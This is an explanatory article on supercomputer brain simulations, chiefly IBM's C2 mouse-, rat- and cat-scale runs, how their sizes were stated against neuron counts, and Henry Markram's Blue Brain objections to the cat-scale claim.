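# Supercomputer and neuromorphic simulations announced as matching a brain, and what they showed

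## What a brain simulation computes and how its size is stated

A brain simulation is a computer program that models nerve cells and the connections between them, and calculates how their electrical activity changes over time. Neuroscientists use such programs to test ideas about circuits they cannot record in full. Computer engineers use them to test supercomputers and design new kinds of chip. Since 2007, some of these simulations and chips have been large enough for people to compare them with the brain of a mouse, rat, cat or person. A brain-equivalence claim is a statement, by the builders or the press, that a simulation or chip matches a brain or a stated fraction of one.

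The best-known series of claims began at IBM, where a group led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha reported mouse-scale and rat-scale simulations in 2007. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009) described the group's 2009 run as one that "exceeds the scale of a cat cortex". Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, called the cat claim a hoax. A 2013 run on Japan's K computer became famous as a simulation of one percent of a brain. The argument shifted to capacity and energy with two purpose-built systems, SpiNNaker in Manchester and IBM's TrueNorth chip. For TrueNorth, Modha (2012) also reported a supercomputer simulation of 65 billion neurons. In 2026 a run on the LineShine supercomputer reached 86 billion, the usual figure for a human brain.

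### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other neurons and sends out its own signal when enough of them arrive close together. Branches called dendrites take in the input, and a long fibre called the axon carries the output, a pulse of about a millisecond called a spike. A neuron sends either a whole spike or none, so it signals through when it fires and how often. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, in hertz.

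A synapse is the contact between one neuron's axon and another neuron. A spike arriving there slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or weight. Weights change with use, and most neuroscientists think learning depends on these changes, so some simulations include rules for them. In the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, each neuron sends spikes to thousands of others and fires rather slowly, at up to about ten spikes per second according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025).

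A spiking network is a simulated network whose neurons communicate in this way. The simplest widely used model of its neurons is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has one equation:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and $dV/dt$ is its rate of change. $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage the neuron returns to without input. $I(t)$ is the total current from the synapses at time $t$, and $R$, the membrane's resistance, converts that current into a voltage. The effect of past input fades as charge leaks away, and a smaller time constant $\tau$ means a faster leak. The equation does not produce spikes, so the model adds a rule that when $V$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, the neuron emits a spike and $V$ jumps to a reset value.

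Each update takes little arithmetic. Plausible values are a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50 millivolts, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a time step of 1 millisecond. With no input, a neuron at −60 millivolts moves one twentieth of the way back to rest in one step, to −60.5. If the input current makes $R\,I$ equal to 30 millivolts, the neuron rises to −59 instead, and if the current persists it will cross the threshold and fire.

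### One time step of a spiking network

Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, distinguish two ways of running such a network. An event-driven program touches a neuron only when it receives or emits a spike. A clock-driven program, the commoner kind, updates all neurons at every tick, and one tick goes like this:

1. The program advances every neuron's equation by one step, often 0.1 or 1 millisecond.
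2. It checks which voltages have reached the threshold, notes a spike for each of those neurons and resets them.
3. It looks up the targets of every neuron that spiked and schedules the arrivals. Signals take time to travel along an axon, so the program keeps a ring of slots, one for each coming tick. A spike with a delay of 15 ticks goes into the slot 15 places ahead.
4. It opens the slot for the present tick and adds the weight of each synapse listed there to the input of the target neuron.

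A simulated neuron with 10,000 synapses usually doesn't need a separate equation for the fading effect of each one. Brette and colleagues explain that synapses whose effects fade at the same rate can share a single variable, to which each arriving spike adds its synapse's weight. This reduces the arithmetic, but if every synapse has its own weight, the program still has to store all 10,000 weights. For a network of 10^14 synapses, even one byte per weight comes to 100 terabytes.

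The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, the basic unit of work in a spiking network. With $N$ neurons, $p$ synapses per neuron and an average firing rate $F$, one second of brain time contains $N \times p \times F$ of them. Brette and colleagues write the total cost of that second as

$$c_U \frac{N}{dt} + c_P\, N\, p\, F$$

where $dt$ is the length of a step, $c_U$ the cost of updating one neuron once and $c_P$ the cost of one synaptic event. At 1 hertz, 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates and receives 10,000 synaptic events per second. An update usually costs more than an event, so updating would take most of the time.

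That calculation assumes a single processor. When a network is spread over thousands of processors, most spikes have to travel between them, and Golosio and colleagues identify this traffic as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. They estimate that a patch of cortex smaller than a square millimetre can produce a billion synaptic events per second.

### Detail, speed and hardware

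The integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron, a model neuron with no shape, described by one or a few equations. Real neurons have long branching dendrites, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. A compartmental neuron model divides the cell into many electrically coupled pieces that follow its branches, each with its own equations, so each neuron takes more computation. In networks of compartmental neurons, much of the computation goes into solving the equations inside each cell. Point neurons take little computation to update, so the machine spends much of its time handling spikes instead. Two networks with the same number of neurons can therefore require very different amounts and kinds of computation.

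The slow-down factor is the number of seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain time. A factor of 1 is real time. Golosio and colleagues ran a model of 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 graphics processors at a factor of about 15. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. According to acamedia.info's *large brain simulations*, one second of its activity took 50 days on 27 processors, a factor of about 4.3 million.

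A slow-down factor means little without the firing rate, since a network whose neurons fire less often has fewer synaptic events to process. Modha (2007), IBM's report on its rat-scale simulation, gives 9 seconds of computing per second of model time for each hertz of average firing rate. The same network would therefore run at a factor of 9 when its neurons fire once a second on average, and about 45 when they fire five times.

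Computer builders measure speed in floating-point arithmetic operations per second (flop/s). Peak speed is the most a machine could reach, and sustained speed is what it reached in a given run. In simulations of spiking networks, sustained speed can be far below peak, because each synaptic event requires one addition and an access to a distant memory location, and the arithmetic units sit idle during the access. This is one reason engineers build neuromorphic machines, which are designed to run spiking networks and usually have memory placed beside many small processors.

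### How many neurons there are to match

The standard figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the cerebral cortex makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass but holds only 16 billion neurons, or 19 percent. The cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the brain, holds another 69 billion. A model of the cerebellum alone could therefore reach 80 percent of the human neuron count.

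The figure is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four men's brains and calculated that, with so small a sample, the average could be between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found by the same method used the brains of five elderly women and gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely touch, and nobody has explained the difference. Separate counts of the cortex and cerebellum by other methods add up to more than 120 billion.

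The human cortex is usually taken to have 16 to 20 billion neurons. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives averages of 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men, from 94 Danish brains, but individuals ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. So a simulation could have as many neurons as one healthy person's cortex and only about half as many as another's.

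Animal figures come from even fewer specimens. In *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013) found about 5 million neurons in each half of the mouse cortex, excluding the hippocampus. An earlier count that included the hippocampus was 13.7 million for both halves together. Walløe and colleagues list 20 million for the rat. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) counted the neurons in half the brain of a single cat and doubled the result, which gave 250 million in the cortex and 1.2 billion in the whole brain.

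IBM used different numbers. The cat and human cortex figures below come from TechNewsWorld's *IBM Researchers Go Way Beyond AI With Cat-Like Cognitive Computing*, and the rodent figures are the sizes of the models in Modha's 2007 report.

| Cortex | Neurons, by cell counts | Neurons, as IBM defined full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | about 10 million (13.7 million with hippocampus) | 16 million |
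| Rat | 20 million | 55 million |
| Cat | 250 million | 760 million |
| Human | 16 to 23 billion in most counts | 22 billion |

For the animals, the discrepancy led IBM to understate the size of its simulations relative to the cortex. IBM assigned 760 million neurons to a cat, about three times the 2017 count for the cat cortex. IBM's figure for the mouse cortex also changed. The 2007 report used 16 million neurons, but Modha (2009) lists a run of 8 million as 40 percent of mouse scale, which implies a full cortex of 20 million.

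Researchers estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, both of which are uncertain. Estimates usually fall between 10^14 and 10^15. Izhikevich got 10^15 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10,000 synapses each. That average is typical of cortical neurons but probably too high for the whole brain, because most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells with only a few inputs each. IBM's total for the cortex alone was 2.2 × 10^14.

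*On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the product because every synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct if the average counts both incoming and outgoing synapses. If it counts only incoming ones, as $p$ in effect does in the cost formula, the full product is the total number of synapses.

### One percent of what?

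In March 2009 the IBM group ran a network that it called one percent of human scale. Its share of the human brain ranges from 0.2 to 2 percent, depending on whether neurons or synapses are counted and which total is used. By Modha's account, the network had 200 million neurons and 2 trillion synapses. The neurons are 1 percent of a cortex of 20 billion, 1.25 percent of a cortex of 16 billion, and 0.23 percent of the 86 billion in the whole brain. The synapses are 2 percent of 10^14 or 0.2 percent of 10^15.

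Press reports often present a fraction of the cortex as a fraction of the whole brain. Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, described IBM's simulation of about a billion neurons and gave the brain roughly 20 billion, which is a figure for the cortex. A billion neurons are about 1.2 percent of the whole brain's 86 billion.

### Five things that "equal to a brain" may mean

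Choosing a denominator settles only the question of size. Someone who announces that a machine equals a cat's brain may mean that it has as many neurons and synapses, runs at the same speed, has equally detailed parts, has the same wiring, or behaves the same way. A simulation can achieve any one of the first three without the others. The IBM group mostly claimed to match the number of neurons and synapses. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) describes Modha correcting journalists who wrote of a cat brain and insisting on "cat-scale".

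The same hardware limits how many neurons a simulation can include, how fast it runs and how detailed each neuron is. A team with a fixed machine can add neurons and accept a larger slow-down factor, or give each neuron more compartments and simulate fewer of them. The clear target for speed is a slow-down factor of 1, but there is no such target for detail because neuroscientists disagree about how much of a neuron's machinery matters. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist interviewed by IEEE Spectrum, asked whether the essential unit was the neuron, the ion channel (a pore in the membrane) or the spine on which a synapse sits.

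Copying a brain's wiring requires a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and that map has to be measured no matter how large the computer is. Builders of large simulations generally use statistics instead. They set the average number of connections that one type of neuron makes with another, and the program draws the individual connections at random. The IBM models took these statistics from studies of mammalian cortex, so they have a cortex's average connectivity but not the particular connections that a living cat has acquired by growing up and learning.

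Behaviour in a modest sense can mean waves and rhythms of activity that resemble recordings from real tissue, which the IBM group did report. It can also mean doing what the animal does, and Modha stated bluntly in his 2009 announcement that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat".

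## Matching a brain by neuron count: IBM's mouse, rat and cat simulations

IBM's group used one cortical simulator, C2, for all its mouse, rat and cat simulations. It ran on Blue Gene, IBM's line of supercomputers, which combined thousands of fairly slow processors. IBM researchers had simulated 512 neurons in 1956, as Modha (2007) recalled in *FAQs and Summary*. C2's first reported network, half a century later, had 8 million neurons, and its largest, in 2009, had 1.6 billion.

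### How C2 worked

C2 used point neurons and updated all of them at every time step, which was 1 millisecond in the 2007 runs. It updated a synapse only after one of the two neurons it joined had fired. A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 steps, so almost all the work of updating every synapse at every step would be wasted.

Because its synapses could learn, C2 had to update each synapse whenever the neuron on either side fired. The learning rule, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. If neurons fire once per second on average, each synapse needs two updates per second of brain time. For a rat-scale network, Modha counted 896 billion synapse updates in that second, compared with 55 billion neuron updates. Ananthanarayanan and Modha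 reported in *Scaling, Stability, and Synchronization in Mouse-sized (and Larger) Cortical Simulations* (2007) that switching the rule off in a mouse-sized network cut the time needed to simulate 5 seconds of activity from 168 seconds to 75.

Each processor held a share of the neurons and synapses, so spikes had to travel between processors. If every neuron fires once a second and has 8,000 targets, a rat-scale network must deliver about 448 billion spikes per second of simulated time. C2 reduced the traffic by bundling spikes into shared messages, and it synchronized the processors at every time step.

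Memory set the size of the network. A team can wait longer for a slow simulation, but C2 had to keep every synapse in working memory to run at a useful speed. Modha's budget allowed 16 bytes per synapse, and the neurons took up almost nothing in comparison. The largest network that a machine could hold was therefore roughly

$$N = \frac{M}{b\,p}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $M$ the memory in bytes, $b$ the bytes per synapse and $p$ the number of synapses per neuron. For a given machine, doubling $p$ halves $N$. The neuron count in the announcements thus depended partly on how many synapses the group chose to give each neuron.

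### From half a mouse cortex to a rat's

These were C2's main runs. The 2007 slow-down factors are for an average firing rate of 1 hertz. The 2009 factors come from IBM's announcement, which gave no firing rate for them.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Time step | Slow-down factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half mouse cortex, February 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 1 ms | 10 |
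| Mouse-sized, February 2007 | 16 million | 131 billion | 8,192 | 4 TB | 1 ms | 7 |
| Rat-scale, November 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | 1 ms | 9 |
| "One percent" of human scale, March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 32 TB | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 |
| Cat-scale, measured wiring, November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 |
| Cat-scale, probabilistic wiring, November 2009 | 0.9 billion | 9 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 |

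Memory already limited the first run. Half of a mouse's cortex has about 8 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each, according to *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007). The group simulated all 8 million neurons, but the machine's terabyte of memory held only 6,300 synapses for each, about a fifth fewer than in the mouse. Live Science's headline was *Computers Simulate 50 Percent of a Mouse Brain*, though the model left out everything below the cortex.

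Ananthanarayanan and Modha next simulated a network the size of the whole mouse cortex. They then used a machine with twice the memory to double the number of synapses per neuron to 16,000, and pointed out that they could have doubled the number of neurons instead.

The rat-scale run used twice as many processors again. Its network had about seven times as many neurons as the group's first one and ran at about the same speed. Modha answered "no" to the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" He called any simulation a kind of "cartoon" and wrote that the group wanted to include only the details that might help explain how the brain computes, and was not aiming for biophysical realism.

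### The two runs on Dawn

Dawn was a new Blue Gene machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 147,456 processors, each with a gigabyte of memory. In *The cat is out of the bag*, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) reported two simulations that each filled nearly all of Dawn's memory.

In the simulation with 1.6 billion neurons, the connections matched statistics measured in a detailed study of the cat's cortex, including the links between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. Each neuron had about 5,500 synapses. In the simulation with 900 million neurons, each neuron had 10,000 synapses, and the program chose the connections at random according to set probabilities.

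The memory formula correctly predicts the size of both networks. At 16 bytes per synapse, 144 terabytes hold 9 trillion synapses, enough for 900 million neurons with 10,000 synapses each or 1.6 billion with 5,500 each. The larger neuron count came from giving each neuron fewer synapses, and the two networks had almost the same number of synapses in total. IBM usually summarizes the work as 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, which are rounded figures that don't exactly match either run.

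Both simulations used time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a tenth as long as in 2007, so neuron updates made up a larger share of the computation. The earlier rat-scale network needed about 6 percent as many neuron updates as synapse updates. The network of 1.6 billion neurons needed 16 trillion neuron updates per second of brain time, nearly as many as the 18 trillion synapse updates it would need at a firing rate of 1 hertz. The synapses were also modeled in more detail, with separate time courses for the four main types of synaptic channel in the cortex.

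These simulations ran much more slowly than the rat-scale one. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, gave a slowdown factor of 100 to 1,000, but also one of 83 for a network he described as 4.5 percent of the human cortex. Adee (2009), in *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator*, reported that 5 seconds of activity took 500 seconds to compute, a factor of 100. None of these figures comes with a firing rate, so they can't be compared directly with the rat-scale run's 9 seconds per hertz.

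### From "scale" to "cleverer than a cat"

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues wrote that their simulations "exceed the scale of the cat cortex". This was correct for both networks by IBM's own figures for the cat's cortex, 760 million neurons and 6 trillion synapses. Each network had about 1.5 times as many synapses, while one had 1.2 times as many neurons and the other 2.1 times. The later count of 250 million neurons in the cat's cortex widens the margin in neurons. The claim is less secure for the whole brain, which Adee mentioned instead of the cortex. The same later count gives a cat's brain about 1.2 billion neurons, which is more than the smaller network had but fewer than the larger one.

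The supercomputer's capacity determined the size of the simulation, and "cat" was a label for that size. When TechNewsWorld asked how the group had arrived at a size between a cat's brain and a human's, Modha replied that this was the best it could do with the available supercomputer.

IBM's press release (2009) kept the word "scale" but opened by describing progress towards a computer that emulates the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action and cognition. It also called the work the first "near real-time" simulation of its size. In 2007 the group had used that phrase for slow-down factors of about 10. At factors of 83 to 1,000, simulating one second of brain activity takes between 83 seconds and 17 minutes. Terdiman, in *IBM Making Computers to Rival Human Brain*, dropped the "near" and called it a real-time simulation.

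Journalists also treated the network's size as a measure of its ability. Terdiman wrote that it exceeded what a cat's cortex is "capable of", and attributed the statement to Modha. TechRadar's headline was *IBM's latest supercomputer is cleverer than a cat*. A writer for Discover said that the simulation "packs more brainpower than a cat" and credited the simulation to BlueMatter, a separate method for tracing nerve fibres in human brain scans.

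One demonstration shows most clearly how reports of the network's activity differed from the activity itself. The group presented an image of the IBM logo to the network and filmed the response as it spread from one population of neurons to the next. *The Supercomputer That 'Thinks' Like A Cat*, a news story whose own text denied that the computer thought like a cat, described this as different parts of a simulated brain working together to identify the image. Modha had written that the film showed how activity spreads and that the network was "NOT learning the IBM logo".

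Modha published that caveat on the day of the announcement, along with his remark that the cat-scale simulation did not chase the rat. He explained that neuroscience could not yet provide "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system". The group had combined features that many neuroscientists thought important, such as learning synapses and realistic average connectivity, without knowing which arrangement of them would produce perception or thought. Careful readers of his post would have understood that the simulation was not a working cat brain, but readers of the press release could much more easily have thought it was.

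### What the Gordon Bell Prize rewarded

The day after the announcement, the paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery awards for achievements in high-performance computing. According to Vu, it won in the special category, for innovative techniques that produce new levels of performance on a real application.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues reported that their program had nearly perfect weak scaling, which means that the running time stayed almost the same when they enlarged the network in proportion to the number of processors. They described its strong scaling as attractive, which means that a network of fixed size ran considerably faster on more processors. Both kinds of scaling matter for such a prize, and both are hard to achieve when every processor has to exchange spikes with many others. The runs were also a demanding test of the laboratory's new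 machine, because they used every node and all of the memory.

The prize therefore supports the claim that C2 could use a very large computer efficiently. None of its criteria concerned how closely the network resembled a cat's cortex.

### Where 4.5 percent came from

Fischetti reported in *Scientific American* in 2011 that IBM had simulated 4.5 percent of the human brain's neurons and synapses. His own figures, about 1 billion of 20 billion neurons and 10 trillion of 200 trillion synapses, give 5 percent.

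Two calculations give 4.5 percent. The network's 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses are exactly 4.5 percent of 20 billion and 200 trillion. The rounded figures of 1 billion and 10 trillion are about 4.5 percent of 22 billion and 220 trillion, the totals for the human cortex that Modha gave TechNewsWorld. Fischetti's article combined the numerator from one calculation with the denominator from the other.

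| Neurons in the simulation | Share of 20 billion (cortex) | Share of 22 billion (cortex) | Share of 86 billion (whole brain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 4.5% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion (rounded) | 5.0% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 1.6 billion | 8.0% | 7.3% | 1.9% |

Measured against 86 billion neurons, the share falls to between 1 and 2 percent. The share of synapses is more uncertain. Estimates for the whole brain usually range from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so nine trillion is between 0.9 and 9 percent of the total.

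C2 modelled the cortex and thalamus but not the cerebellum, which contains most of the human brain's neurons. Modha was therefore right to compare it with the "human cerebral cortex" rather than the whole brain.

### The forecast for 2019

Modha predicted in 2009 that a near real-time simulation at the scale of the human cortex might become possible in 2019, on a supercomputer with 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of 1 exaflop/s (10^18 operations per second). Scaling up the Dawn run gives nearly the same requirements. Dawn had a rated speed of 0.5 petaflop/s (0.5 × 10^15 operations per second) and simulated 4.5 percent of a human cortex 83 times slower than real time. Simulating the whole cortex in real time would require 83 times Dawn's speed, multiplied by another 22 for the larger network, or 0.92 exaflop/s. Dividing Dawn's memory by 4.5 percent gives 3.2 petabytes.

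Two years earlier, Modha had scaled up the rat-scale run in the same way and estimated that it would need the same 3.2 petabytes of memory but a much lower speed, 36.8 petaflop/s. The memory requirement did not change because a synapse still took about 16 bytes. The speed requirement rose 27-fold, partly because the target was stricter. The 2007 estimate was for a simulation that took 9 seconds to simulate one second of brain time at 1 hertz, and real time would have required about 0.33 exaflop/s. The finer time step and more elaborate synapses probably account for most of the remaining increase.

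Both estimates used the same number of neurons for a human cortex. The forecast is therefore an estimate of how much computing C2 would need with a particular model of neurons and synapses on a machine like Blue Gene, not of how much computing a brain does. Modha had made a similar point in 2007, writing that one must first agree on how complex the neurons and synapses should be, and that more complex ones would need more resources.

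Fischetti reported that IBM expected to need 880,000 processors to rival the human cortex and hoped to have them by 2019. He also gave figures of 24,576 for a cat and 512 for a mouse. The mouse figure is far lower than the 8,192 processors that the mouse-sized network had used in 2007. The figures make sense if they count Blue Gene nodes, each with four processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. In that case, 880,000 nodes would have 3.52 petabytes of memory, exactly 16 bytes for each of 220 trillion synapses.

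The forecast assumed that supercomputers would keep improving at the rate of roughly the previous 15 years. They improved slightly more slowly, and the TOP500 list, which ranks them by a standard benchmark, had no exaflop machine until 2022. In 2012, without an exaflop machine, the IBM group simulated 530 billion neurons of the kind planned for its TrueNorth chip. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, as Wong, Preissl and colleagues reported in *10^14*.

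Energy was the other obstacle. Dawn drew 1.4 megawatts, and according to Adee, IBM projected that a human-scale simulation in real time would need its own nuclear power plant. Terdiman's article, by contrast, opened by suggesting that computers could mimic the human brain's "power and efficiency" within ten years. Modha hoped to build efficient chips, but the 2019 forecast was about the size of a simulation on a conventional supercomputer.

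### What a matched neuron count establishes

Matching the number of neurons and synapses in a cortex shows that a computer can store and update that many connections, which was an achievement in computing in 2009. We learn very little from the match about whether the network behaves like a cortex, and IBM's mouse-sized network is good evidence of this.

Ananthanarayanan and Modha built that network from 32,768 groups of 500 neurons and connected each group to 100 others chosen at random. They wrote that the structure was "not intended to capture detailed anatomy of the mouse brain". It had the right number of neurons and synapses, but most settings did not produce steady activity. Depending on how strong they allowed the synapses to become and how often they stimulated the neurons, the firing died away, continued, or grew into an avalanche in which a large share of the neurons fired together.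 In the steady run they timed, they gave every neuron a stimulus strong enough to make it fire four times a second. The neurons fired an average of 4.95 times a second, so the stimulus alone could account for about four-fifths of the spikes.

IBM presented C2 as an instrument for testing hypotheses about the brain, comparing it to a linear accelerator or an electron microscope. This case for large simulations did not depend on equivalence with an animal. Modha argued that the best experimental methods could record from perhaps a few hundred brain regions at once, while his group could record from billions of parts of the model, change a setting and run it again. He also reported that a stimulus spread through the 2009 model in much the same pattern that experimenters had seen in brains, and that the network alternated between active and quiet periods as a brain does during sleep. These comparisons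 support the model's use as an instrument better than its neuron count does, because the results could have differed from those in real brains.

It is less clear that the simulator had to be so large. A network with hundreds of millions of neurons can include long-range circuits between areas for vision, movement and other functions, which a small patch of cortex cannot. The 2009 model did not yet have these circuits. Modha wrote that the group was still dividing the model's cortex into distinct areas and adding the connections between them. At that size, the simulation also ran several hundred times slower than real time. In 2007 Modha had valued C2 because researchers could use it almost interactively, and the slowdown largely removed that advantage.

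The neuron count mattered more for IBM's other purpose, designing chips. The work was part of SyNAPSE, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA funded the development of brain-like hardware. Engineers could replace C2's simulated biological neurons with models of planned electronic ones and see how a large system would behave before building it. Modha described the cat-scale network as equivalent to 1,000 chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. Andreas Andreou, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University who was generally sceptical of attempts to reverse-engineer the brain, told Adee the work was exciting because it provided data for designing specialised processors.

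Neuroscientist Jim Olds went further than IBM, telling Adee that each neuron in the network was "a faithful reproduction of what we now know about neurons". In 2007, Modha himself held that real neurons and synapses were far richer than the simple models his group could simulate. IEEE Spectrum reported that a few days after the cat announcement, Henry Markram, whose project modelled the branches of individual neurons, sent an open letter calling the paper a hoax.

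## Detail inside the neuron: the Blue Brain rebuttal

On 23 November 2009, five days after the cat announcement, Henry Markram wrote to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) quoted Markram calling the work a "scam", a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". His main scientific objection was that IBM's model neurons had almost no internal detail, so nobody could learn anything about a cat by simulating a billion of them.

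Markram was one of the first to measure how a synapse changes with the relative timing of two neurons' spikes, the effect that C2's learning rule imitates. He was also IBM's competitor and former partner. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, traces the partnership to 2005. That year IBM signed an agreement with Markram's institution, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, to show off the Blue Gene/L supercomputer by simulating a brain. Markram named the project Blue Brain, after IBM's nickname "Big Blue". The relationship soured when Modha started a competing project at IBM's laboratory in Almaden, California. In the letter, which he copied to many reporters, Markram accused Modha of using the animal comparisons to profit from Blue Brain's publicity.

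### The charges against IBM

Markram complained about the model, the software and the publicity together. The last column shows IBM's position before he wrote, taken mostly from Modha's announcement of 18 November.

| Markram's charge | Subject | IBM's earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons are points, without branches or detailed ion channels | Science | Conceded: "single-compartment, phenomenological neurons" |
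| The synapses are trivial | Science | Partly conceded: simplified, but with four channel types and a learning rule |
| The network is nowhere near a cat's brain, or even an ant's | Science | Conceded for behaviour, but not for size |
| Other programs could do the same on a big enough computer | Engineering | Not conceded |
| The work has nothing to do with reverse engineering | Publicity | Not conceded: Modha used the phrase for his long-term goal |
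| Modha deceived the public | Publicity | Not conceded: Modha spoke of "scale" and denied having a working cat brain |

Markram was right about the neurons, but IBM had already described them accurately, and he exaggerated how simple they were. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes him saying that point neurons lack "99.999% of the brain" and use the simplest possible equation. The percentage can't be a measurement, because nobody has a list of everything in a neuron that matters. The equation wasn't the simplest possible either. The model neurons, according to Modha, changed their firing rate as they adapted to their input, which the basic leaky integrate-and-fire neuron does not do.

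The engineering charge was more contentious. Markram wrote that several existing simulators could run such a network, and that his own group had tested tens of millions of point neurons about four years earlier. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* quotes his claim that Blue Brain could repeat the work "immediately, this very second". Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't think other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. He was also impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 percent between processors. His department worked for two of IBM's competitors in the SyNAPSE programme, so he had little reason to flatter IBM. NEST, one of the simulators Markram listed, did run a network of similar size on the K computer, but only in 2013. Other methods could therefore work,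 but Markram had not shown that anyone else could have matched IBM's run in 2009.

He was also shocked that the work had won a Gordon Bell Prize, but that prize was for computing performance, not for realistic neurons.

Markram gave no measure of complexity for his ant comparison. He was wrong if he meant size, since an ant has fewer than a million neurons, but he had a better case on behaviour. Chandler said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet built even a synthetic nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons.

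The accusation of deliberate deception is hard to sustain against Modha. According to The Kurzweil Library, he had said before the announcement that the simulation was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". IBM's press release is easier to criticize because it referred to cognition and "near real-time" speed.

The published replies came mostly from other researchers. Richard Granger, who studied brain circuits at Dartmouth College, told IEEE Spectrum that the field needed large and small models at every level of detail, and praised Markram's as a prominent example. Seung thought Markram had "cast doubt on the whole enterprise", including Markram's own project. Seung wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that the result resembles a brain, and asked how we would know that Markram wasn't a scammer too.

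### How a compartmental neuron works

Blue Brain's answer to the point neuron was a model of the cell's shape and electrical machinery. Building one takes five steps:

1. Researchers inject current into a living neuron in a slice of brain and record its spikes. They also stain the cell and trace its branches in three dimensions.
2. A program cuts the traced branches into short cylinders, the compartments. Each is short enough for the voltage to be nearly the same along its length.
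3. The modellers add ion channels, each of which lets particular charged atoms, such as sodium or potassium, cross the membrane. Many of them open and close as the voltage changes.
4. Nobody can count the channels everywhere on a cell, so an optimization program tries many densities and keeps those that make the model's spikes resemble the recorded ones.
5. The modellers attach each synapse to a particular place on a branch.

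For compartment $i$, the voltage $V_i$ then follows

$$C_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = \sum_j G_{ij}(V_j - V_i) - \sum_k g_{ik}(V_i - E_k) + I_i(t)$$

The capacitance $C_i$ determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The first sum is the current from neighbouring compartments, where $G_{ij}$ is the conductance between compartments $i$ and $j$. The second is the current through each type of ion channel $k$. That current depends on how many channels are open, expressed by $g_{ik}$, and on how far the voltage is from $E_k$, the voltage at which the current stops. $I_i(t)$ is the current from the synapses on that compartment.

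The channels need equations of their own. In the standard description of a sodium channel, the conductance is $\bar g\, m^3 h$, where $\bar g$ is its maximum and $m$ and $h$ are gates that vary between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). Each gate moves towards a value that depends on the voltage:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{m_\infty(V) - m}{\tau_m(V)}$$

With one compartment and a constant leak in place of the channels, the voltage equation becomes that of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which needs an added rule to produce a spike. In a compartmental neuron, the equations themselves produce the spike. A rising voltage opens sodium channels, and the current that enters through them raises the voltage further.

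The location of a synapse also matters, but a simple point neuron adds up its inputs without regard to location. An input at the tip of a dendrite weakens on its way to the cell body, and several inputs arriving close together on one branch can set off a local surge that they would not cause if they were spread over the cell.

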